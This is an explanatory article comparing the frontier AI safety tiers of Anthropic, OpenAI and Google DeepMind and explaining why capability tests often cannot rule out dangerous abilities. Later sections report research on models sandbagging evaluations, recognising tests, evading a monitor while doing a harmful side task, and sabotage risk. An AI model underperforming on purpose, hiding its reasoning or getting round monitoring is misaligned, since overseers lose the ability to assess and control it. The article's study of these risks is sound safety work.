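# Frontier AI safety tiers and precautionary deployment

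## How safety tiers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Frontier AI safety tiers are levels that AI developers use to decide how strongly to protect their most capable models. Each tier pairs a degree of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a beginner make a biological weapon, with the protections that the developer promises for any model that capable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write and publish their own framework of tiers, and each company judges which tier its own models belong in.

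A capability threshold is a specified ability that calls for stronger protections once a model has it. Tests often do not show clearly whether a model has reached the threshold. The developer may be unable to rule the capability out, meaning that it cannot show with enough confidence that the model falls below the threshold, even though it has no proof that the model has reached it. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and it released the model under the higher tier's protections. In a precautionary classification like this one, the developer treats the model as if it had reached the threshold. The resulting safeguards are provisional protections, which the developer may keep, change or remove in light of later evidence.

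In a release of this kind, the developer claims that its evidence was too weak to justify the lighter protections, and that the heavier ones are in place and meet the tier's standard. It does not claim that the model can do the dangerous thing, or that the model is harmless, since some risk remains even with the safeguards in place. OpenAI gave an example of how narrow the claim can be in August 2026, when it said that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the highest cybersecurity level in its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company called this a preliminary assessment and had not classified the model at that level. Twenty-five days after the first announcement, having run more tests, the company stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold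 for that level.

### Where the tiers came from

The tiers rest on a conditional promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will put a set of safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive can still agree on what should happen when they do, and a developer need not hold back today's model over a danger that only a later one would pose. This works only if someone notices the capability in time and the safeguards are ready by then.

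METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, set out this form of commitment in September 2023, calling it a "responsible scaling policy". Anthropic published the first such policy the same month, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still credits METR with the idea. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which it described as a "living document" for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks. Google published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit, promising to publish their own risk thresholds and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

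The firms also borrowed from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework by Meta informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The similarities between the firms' frameworks are therefore only weak evidence that each firm independently judged the same thresholds to be right.

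Anthropic took the name and numbering of its AI Safety Levels (ASL) from the biosafety levels of American laboratories, which run from BSL-1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy people ill, to BSL-4, for agents such as the Ebola virus. Both systems match the safeguards to the danger. Until October 2024, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or a set of safeguards. Anthropic then restricted the term to the safeguards and used separate capability thresholds to determine which models need them. This made the system more like biosafety, where the levels describe laboratories and their working practices, and a separate scheme of risk groups classifies the organisms.

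The comparison with biosafety levels is weaker on knowledge of the hazard, which matters a good deal for precautionary releases. A laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, and doctors have learned from past infections what it does. An AI developer has to test a newly trained model to find out what it can do, and users may find better ways to draw out its abilities after release. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The purposes also differ, because a BSL-4 laboratory exists to contain the agent, whereas an AI company sells access to the model. Much of an AI tier therefore concerns safe use by outsiders, for which biological containment offers no guide. It is also doubtful that AI capabilities fit a ladder of separate levels. Anthropic conceded in March 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in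 discrete levels", and it dropped an earlier promise to define the tests for each next level by the time it had built models at the current one.

### Anthropic: two standards in each level

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when the company released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. It required every Anthropic model to meet ASL-2 by default, unless the model reached a threshold or Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below one. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

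Two of the thresholds concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches CBRN-3 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic measures this as uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can achieve. It compares an attacker with full access to the model to one with the online resources of 2023. Both start without specialist training and have money and up to a year. CBRN-4 concerns moderately resourced state programmes that already employ expert teams. Anthropic's working definition is a model that lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

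The other two thresholds concern AI research itself. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. AI R&D-5 is a dramatic speeding-up of AI progress, and here Anthropic gives a number. Its measure, effective compute, counts the computation that goes into training a model together with gains from better methods. Anthropic estimated that training computation had grown 4.2-fold a year up to 2024, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3:

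4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 per year

A model would cross AI R&D-5 if the world's most capable model gained two years' worth of such progress in one year, or if Anthropic projected that it would. At 35-fold a year, two years of progress is 35² = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000-fold. This figure is uncertain because the 35 includes an informal estimate of improvements after training, and squaring magnifies any error. If those improvements had been worth a factor of 2, the threshold would be roughly 550-fold. Anthropic accepted a simpler way to rule out both research thresholds, which was to show that the model could not yet carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours.

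Anthropic divides each level into a deployment standard and a security standard, because the safeguards a threshold calls for depend on how the harm would come about. The deployment standard covers use of the model by customers and Anthropic's own staff. The security standard covers theft, above all of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security against theft doesn't stop a customer with a valid account from misusing the model. Refusals and filters may stop that customer from getting help with a weapon, but they don't stop a thief, who can run the weights on other machines without the developer's safeguards.

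CBRN-3 therefore requires both ASL-3 standards, security and deployment. AI R&D-4 requires only the ASL-3 security standard, plus a written case that Anthropic has found and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require both ASL-4 standards, which it had not yet written, and set the ASL-4 security standard as the minimum for AI R&D-5. The security and deployment standards also apply at different times. Once Anthropic meets the ASL-3 security standard, it may keep training models at least as capable as the one that triggered the standard, even if it does not yet meet the deployment standard.

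ASL-2 requires security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 extends this to criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state programmes that attack broadly without singling Anthropic out. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically and, since version 2.2, "sophisticated insiders", meaning any employee who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The earlier text excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at CBRN-3 do not warrant protection against the broader group. That may well be right, since the main worry at CBRN-3 is a large number of unskilled users. But the change came eight days before the company released its first model under ASL-3, and a commitment to apply safeguards at a given threshold is weaker if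 the company can redefine those safeguards as the threshold approaches.

If a model needs ASL-3 protections and Anthropic cannot put them in place immediately, the policy allows interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending questions on certain subjects to a weaker model. If it cannot do that either, Anthropic must withdraw the model or, where the problem is security, delete the weights. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely. Version 2.2 of the policy set no threshold for cyberattacks. It listed them as a capability to study and left open whether they would need stronger protections.

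### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Version 2 of its framework, dated 15 April 2025, dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they were not used in practice. This version also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet that definition, although Help Net Security still listed it among the risk areas in August 2026.

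OpenAI classes a model as High if it makes an existing route to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and as Critical if it opens an unprecedented one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical model.

OpenAI applies security controls to a High model while still developing it, but requires safeguards against misuse only by the time it deploys the model. A model that is High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally, because a model that can get round the company's monitoring or sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) could weaken its control over every other risk. A model that is High only in self-improvement needs only the security controls.

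OpenAI had not worked out the protections for Critical when it wrote version 2. In all three areas, version 2 calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced a revision of the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. Astra received its Critical designation two weeks later, apparently before any successor to version 2 had come out. By 18 August, OpenAI already required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and had paused a significant share of that work until it could meet the new requirement.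 OpenAI described its response to Astra as the principle it had followed in June 2025, when its models were approaching High in biology, but version 2 sets out in some detail what High requires and does not do so for Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* instead arranges the protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse and misalignment at external release.

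The frameworks also leave open how much protection is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, called the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the parts on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The text supports this objection, since OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, offers its tables of safeguards as illustrations, and lets an internal group judge what is sufficient. The objection also applies to Google, which refers to an "acceptable level" of risk, and to a lesser extent to Anthropic. Anthropic requires testers to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, but it doesn't specify the hours of testing or the pass mark.

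### Google DeepMind: critical, alert and tracked levels

Google DeepMind works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). The framework's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To define a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities it would need to do so.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has five critical capability levels (CCLs). Three concern misuse: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation, the last of which Google marks as exploratory. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same total cost.

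Like Anthropic, Google treats deployment and security separately. For security, it recommends a level for each CCL on a scale from RAND, an American research institute: "2+" (RAND's level 2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers) for the three misuse CCLs, 3 for acceleration and 4 for automation. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Google may adopt lower levels itself if, for example, its security matches what others apply to similar models. For deployment, it prescribes a procedure rather than a list of safeguards. Staff build safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. For a CCL, they also write a safety case, an assessable argument that the severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For misuse CCLs, this procedure applies only to external releases, so internal use and further development can continue without it. For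 the AI research CCLs, it also applies to high-risk uses inside the company.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL because it assesses its models at intervals, and a model could pass a CCL between assessments. When a model reaches the threshold, experts estimate how close it is to the CCL, and Google draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on the CCL's protections. If the experts find that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to move the alert threshold. That is a sensible response to an alert that comes too early, but it means that reaching the threshold guarantees an investigation and only makes protections likely.

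Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are based on the size of the harm, whereas alert thresholds measure how soon a model may reach a CCL. A tracked level covers harm that is "significant but not severe", and a model could stay at one indefinitely without coming near a CCL. Google has defined two. One is for CBRN weapons. The other is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting in which it runs. A model reaches this second level when its abilities are such that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Unusually, a failure to rule out the danger is enough to place a model at the level. Google must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk internal uses.

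### One imaginary model under three frameworks

All three developers have thresholds for biological weapons, which makes it possible to compare them line by line.

| Threshold | Wording, in brief | Whom the model helps | Required protections | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significant help in making or obtaining and using CBRN weapons, against 2023 online resources | People with a basic technical background | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
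| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantial uplift to weapons development, for example through novel designs | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | ASL-4 standards expected; content not yet written | As for CBRN-3 |
| OpenAI, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats, against the tools of 2021 | Novices with a basic relevant background | High security controls; High misuse safeguards before external release | Chief executive or a delegate, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
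| OpenAI, Critical | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full making of a biological threat without human intervention | Experts; in the second case the model works alone through connected equipment | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | As for High |
| Google, CBRN tracked level | Uplift with a material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm | Actors with low to medium resources | Acceptable residual risk before external release; security that Google judges adequate | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
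| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale", against a world without generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources | As for the tracked level, plus a safety case; security level 2+ recommended | As for the tracked level |

Suppose a developer tests a new model on volunteers who have science degrees but no specialist training. Using the model, most of them work out a credible plan for producing and spreading a known contagious pathogen, while almost none do using a search engine and the online resources of a few years ago. Experts who try the model learn little from it, and it cannot operate laboratory equipment.

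The model fits Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 almost word for word. It needs both ASL-3 standards, and a follow-up assessment must then confirm that it is well short of CBRN-4, as the experts' results suggest. OpenAI would classify the model as High because it gives novices real help with a known threat, but not as Critical, because it neither leads experts to a new threat nor completes the work alone. Google DeepMind's threshold also depends on the scale of the harm. The model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 because a contagious pathogen could kill very many people. The three frameworks agree on this example, and all call for protection against both misuse and theft.

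If the pathogen were instead a chemical agent that could kill a few dozen people in a closed room, Google's tracked level would apply, and the model would need no safety case. OpenAI's definition of High includes known chemical threats, but its framework is about severe harm, with thousands of victims, so its advisers could reasonably decide either way. Anthropic's wording sets no minimum number of deaths. The company shares its more specific list of concerning abilities only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so the public could not tell whether this model would count.

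The frameworks differ most if the original model also enables an expert to develop a dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI would have to classify the model as Critical and stop developing it until the missing safeguards exist. Under Anthropic's framework, a single expert falls somewhere between the beginners covered by CBRN-3 and the state programmes covered by CBRN-4, though novel weapons design is one of the signs of CBRN-4. Google has no CBRN level above uplift level 1, so its formal requirements would not change. If the test results were unclear, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, OpenAI's advisers could order a "deep dive" of expert testing, and Google's staff would check the alert threshold.

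Each developer in the table compares its model with a baseline that becomes more dated over time: the tools of 2021 for OpenAI, the online resources of 2023 for Anthropic, and no generative AI at all for Google. A model can therefore reach the threshold even if it is no more helpful than a rival's product already on sale. Anthropic intends this, because it wants to see how much risk the current generation of models creates in total. But it tests its ASL-3 deployment safeguards by whether attackers can get help that goes far beyond "other available tools". If those tools include rival models, that test becomes easier to pass as the rivals improve, while the threshold stays the same.

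At all three companies, insiders decide whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the evidence is good enough. Before going ahead, they must show their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without it. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can overrule the leadership. Google refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with routes for escalation, but doesn't name a person or committee who must sign off.

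All three companies may also lower their requirements in response to competitors. Anthropic reserved the right to weaken its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and thereby puts the world at serious risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI sets stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a system past the threshold without equivalent protections, judge that its own adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google has no separate clause, but considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it assesses residual risk. Such provisions are reasonable for any single release, because strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm if an equally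 capable model is available elsewhere without them. But if every developer reasons this way, the protections attached to a tier can weaken towards those of the least careful company that has reached it, and of the three only OpenAI promises to remain more protective than that company.

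## Why tests often cannot rule out a dangerous capability

A developer that wants to keep a model under the lighter protections has to defend a negative claim about the model's effect on people, such as that it would not significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. Its evidence is mostly test scores, which measure how the model performed on certain tasks on certain days. Getting from the scores to the claim takes several inferences, and if any one of them is wrong, the scores no longer support the claim.

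Suppose a model answers 10% of a set of hard virology questions correctly, where virologists average 22%. The model may still have the knowledge if the grading software is faulty or if it refused questions it could have answered. An attacker might also get more out of the same model with better prompts, or with tools and extra training that the testers never tried. A novice may get less from the model than the testers did, because they don't know what to ask, or may get help the test never measured, such as a patient explanation of the basics. Whether a plan works in a laboratory is a further question that a written test doesn't settle. The test can also miss a danger if its questions don't cover the routes to a weapon that an attacker would really take. Even if the developer's conclusions are right at the time of the test, they may not hold until the next one, because people keep finding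 new ways to use the model.

High scores are not much easier to interpret, since a model that beats virologists on a written test may be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 under ASL-3 protections, therefore distinguishes two kinds of test. A weak result on a "rule-out" test indicates that the model is below a threshold, while a strong result means only that the test can no longer show that it is. A "rule-in" test has a higher bar, and a strong result on it is evidence of the dangerous capability, though not enough to establish it alone. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests, so even strong results on them cannot establish that a model is dangerous.

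### The four showings in Anthropic's policy

Until 24 February 2026, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required Anthropic to show four things before treating a model as far enough below a threshold. They match the links of the chain fairly closely.

Anthropic had to identify who might attack, by what route, at which steps they would get stuck without the model, and what harm would follow. It also had to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat that carried substantial risk. This is difficult for a private company. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that it had only a limited understanding of the relevant attackers, partly because it cannot see restricted information. The company runs its own tests for biological weapons but none for chemical ones, and it leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics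 and guidance. As a result, nearly all the public evidence on a threshold that covers all four kinds of weapon is about biology.

The evaluations had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Anthropic also had to explain the results and check that they came from the model's abilities and not from flaws in the test. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across the autonomy tests for Opus 4.6, Claude found grading failures and problems with the format of submissions. Anthropic runs each of these tests 30 times and usually reports the best result, so it doubted that the errors changed the overall conclusion. It was more concerned that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. A model with bad intentions could in principle distort its own test results that way, though Anthropic found no sign of such intentions.

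Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do. When testers fail to find an ability, they learn only that the methods they tried did not reveal it. Anthropic had to assume that attackers might defeat the safeguards or steal the weights, so it had to test versions without the training that makes a model refuse. It also had to consider the software tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. In the public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A result for Opus 4.6 shows how much the method can affect the outcome. One test asks the model to make a piece of computing code run faster, and Anthropic regards a 300-fold speed-up as worth 40 hours of an expert's time. With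 an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work), Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold. This was more than double its result in the standard set-up, which must therefore have been below about 214-fold and under the 300-fold cut-off.

The last of the four requirements was a forecast of how much the results would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. It was the easiest to meet and gave the least assurance. The next round was due once a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic required only "informal forecasts" of itself, and said it hoped to improve them until they could support judgements about risk. An earlier version of the policy had called for a sixfold safety buffer, and the company later acknowledged that its methods could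 not predict such a buffer with confidence.

### Question sets, expert red-teaming and uplift trials

The easiest tests to run are question sets and other tasks that a computer can administer and grade. Developers can run them on every version of a model and compare the scores with those of human experts. In biology, this comparison can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. On a virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which mixes text with images and gives no credit for partly correct answers, experts average 22.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. On SecureBio's questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, biology PhDs scored 14% on a subset and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%. Opus 4.6 was also the first Anthropic model to exceed the rule-out threshold on all six of a group of computational tasks related to pathogens.

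Anthropic calls such tests "largely saturated", meaning that the model now scores too high for them to show that it lacks the ability. Saturation removes the most easily obtained evidence that the model is safe, though it doesn't mean that the model is dangerous. Replacing the tests takes time, and the replacements saturate too. Anthropic also worries that each model will do a little better than the last and nobody will notice when one crosses an important threshold. For that reason it did not treat the creative biology questions as strong evidence about CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

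In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge its answers. More than a dozen experts, including virologists and immunologists, did this with Opus 4.6, covering stages from the first idea to the spread of a biological agent. They found the model useful for summarising literature and producing many ideas quickly, but it was poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones and invented citations. Red-teaming can reveal problems that no question set anticipated. But it has no comparison group, and it doesn't reliably show how a novice would fare with the same answers, since an expert can immediately spot an invented citation that might mislead a novice.

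In a controlled uplift trial, the organisers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare what they produce. Anthropic ran two such trials with Opus 4.6, both with trained biologists because the open question was whether the model had reached the CBRN-4 threshold. Twenty molecular biology PhDs spent up to 20 hours designing new biological workflows, and those with the model scored about twice as high as those without. But the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold.

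In the other trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin the work, out of a possible 18. A low count is the worrying result. Groups averaged 8.4 failures with Claude Opus 4 in two days, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 in four days, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 in three days. Because groups with more time had fewer failures, the averages provide little evidence about progress between models, including whether Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

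Anthropic also lowered the cut-off for Opus 4.6. It had earlier set an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal of rising capability. After consulting experts, it reduced the figure to 1.8, saying this better reflects how errors delay people in physical work. The average for Opus 4.6 was above both figures, but a later model that brought it down to 3 would have triggered the old signal and will not trigger the new one. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but, as with the insider rule in version 2.2, the company changed the cut-off as its models approached it.

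### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of these tests requires hands-on laboratory work, much of which depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Anthropic reports that experts generally think this knowledge is important, though some believe its value as a barrier is overstated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest direct test so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models were the leading ones at the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that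 normally block dangerous exchanges.

The participants had to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

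Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The data are compatible both with AI seriously hindering novices and with AI making them more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

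The interval is wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they got, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. They therefore also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The people with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish. Both findings suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis after the fact, and its range still includes no benefit.

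Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% (odds ratio 4.16, interval 2.63 to 6.87). The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with and without AI did about equally well. Some of the gap between the computer and laboratory results probably exists because novices need to see laboratory techniques demonstrated, since both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Models also often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and novices could not always tell. Of the laboratory participants with AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph to the model, so better-trained users might have done more with the same systems.

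The trial's result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, up to a point. It does not show that later models are safe, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had about 156 hours in the laboratory, and a determined attacker could take much longer. Newer models make fewer of the kinds of mistakes that held participants back, and users are getting better at prompting them. The trial also does not show that newer models are dangerous, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one project. Someone who can grow cells in a stocked laboratory is still a long way from making a weapon. No comparable trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run a two-month laboratory trial and analysed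 the results, developers have usually replaced the tested models.

### Models that recognise a test

Every test so far assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and so avoid the extra safeguards that a strong result would trigger.

Anthropic checked Opus 4.6 for sandbagging in several ways. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability tests, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging. Anthropic also looked for tasks on which later versions of the model did worse than earlier ones, which could happen if the model had learned to hide an ability during training. Eight of about 200 tasks showed such a drop. Refusals explained three, and other ordinary causes explained three more.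 Anthropic had no clear explanation for the last two, both about CBRN weapons, but after a brief look it thought the variation was benign.

Researchers also suppressed the model's internal signals associated with being tested. In simulated conversations, suppressing one of these signals made the model somewhat more willing to go along with misuse, so ordinary tests may overstate how well it behaves in real use. Its scores on two sets of practical biology questions did not change. This result is more relevant to ruling out a capability, and it counts against sandbagging, but these questions were not among the tests that the policy requires. Anthropic thought that sufficiently subtle sandbagging "could easily go undetected", but considered it unlikely in current models. In July 2026, it reported that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 in internal use had also found no instances of sandbagging.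 Such monitoring would probably reveal clumsy sandbagging, but it is less clear that it would reveal skilful sandbagging.

### What a passed test is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much doubt a good result leaves. Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks a model has a 20% chance of being over a threshold. The developer's test catches 70% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones, and the model passes.

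Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be dangerous, and the test would pass 60 of them. The other 800 would be safe, and it would pass 720. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is therefore

60 / (60 + 720) ≈ 0.077

or about 8%. The test has done useful work, since it cut the risk by more than half. But a one-in-thirteen chance of a model that helps novices to make weapons is hardly what most people would understand by ruling it out.

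The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate, which no test supplies. If the developer had started at 50%, as it might with a model much stronger than the last, the same pass would lower the estimate only to 25%. A second test of the same quality would bring the original 8% down to under 3%, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. Two tests that rely on the same weak prompting, or that both leave out laboratory work, will tend to miss the capability in the same models, so the second pass adds little evidence.

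The numbers are different for a saturated test. Suppose models have improved so much that the test now flags 95% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones. If it flags a new model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises only from 20% to about 22%, so the developer learns almost nothing from the alarming result.

### The same difficulty with AI research

The same argument applies outside biology. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold is the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. This should be the easiest dangerous capability to rule out, because it involves no biological lab work and Anthropic can watch its own staff use the model every day. For a time it was easy to rule out, because the two-to-eight-hour software tasks served as a shortcut.

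Anthropic could no longer use that shortcut with Opus 4.6, because the model had reached or passed most of the marks set for its automated research tests. Anthropic repeated a warning it had first given with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". It still judged both models to be below AI R&D-4, but for Opus 4.6 it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would more likely than not turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

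Anthropic's headline result was that none of the 16 respondents thought so. Initially, though, eleven called it unlikely, three called it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with a yes, so Anthropic contacted all five. Each had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Checking odd answers was reasonable, but Anthropic describes no such follow-up with the eleven who had said no, and checking only the yes answers could only reduce their number. Sixteen employees are also a small sample, and their employer has a commercial interest in the answer.

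To its credit, Anthropic published the original split, called the case for ruling out the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model", and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the release under ASL-3. But he thought the process behind it "is breaking down" and could not be trusted to give the right answer for Opus 5.

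Anthropic responded by writing the report on unintended goals that crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required. Anthropic (2025) had tried out the format on Claude Opus 4, with an outside review by METR, when nothing in its policy depended on the result. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised such a report for later models more capable than Opus 4.5. A revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 corrected the description of this promise, which covers only frontier models. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, the threshold's other requirement, so once the report existed, it mattered much less whether the model had crossed the threshold.

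Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, shortly after releasing the model. The report defines sabotage as a model with access to an organisation's systems acting on its own to tamper with the organisation's work or decisions, in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to develop coherent dangerous goals. It looked for such goals in Opus 4.6, found none, and considers the model very unlikely to be able to hide them from that search. It also argues that the model is not good enough at concealed reasoning or long, complex plans to do ambitious harm under the existing monitoring. Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

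The report was meant to let Anthropic avoid relying on difficult judgements about Opus 4.6's abilities, but it does so only partly, because its last two claims are about what the model cannot do. The test evidence for those claims is mixed. In one exercise, Anthropic told the model to carry out a harmful side task while another model watched its work and its written reasoning. Opus 4.6 did the task without being caught 18% of the time, more often than earlier models, and mentioned it in its reasoning in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. A second test, of sabotage skills, failed to draw out the model's full ability, so Anthropic gave the result little weight. The first claim rests partly on experience with Opus 4.5, a similar model that had been widely used without warning signs. Anthropic accepts that it could not reuse this argument for a model that differed much more from its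 predecessor.

Safety assessments have since relied even more on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (28 May 2026) concludes overall that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is much easier to establish than an absolute limit on what a model can do, but any mistakes Anthropic made in assessing the stronger model carry over to the new assessment.

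## The rule of treating a model as dangerous until shown otherwise

After testing a model against a capability threshold, a developer may have shown that the model is below it, failed to rule out that the model is over it, or shown that the model is over it. Treating the model as over the threshold is a decision about safeguards and provides no new information about the model.

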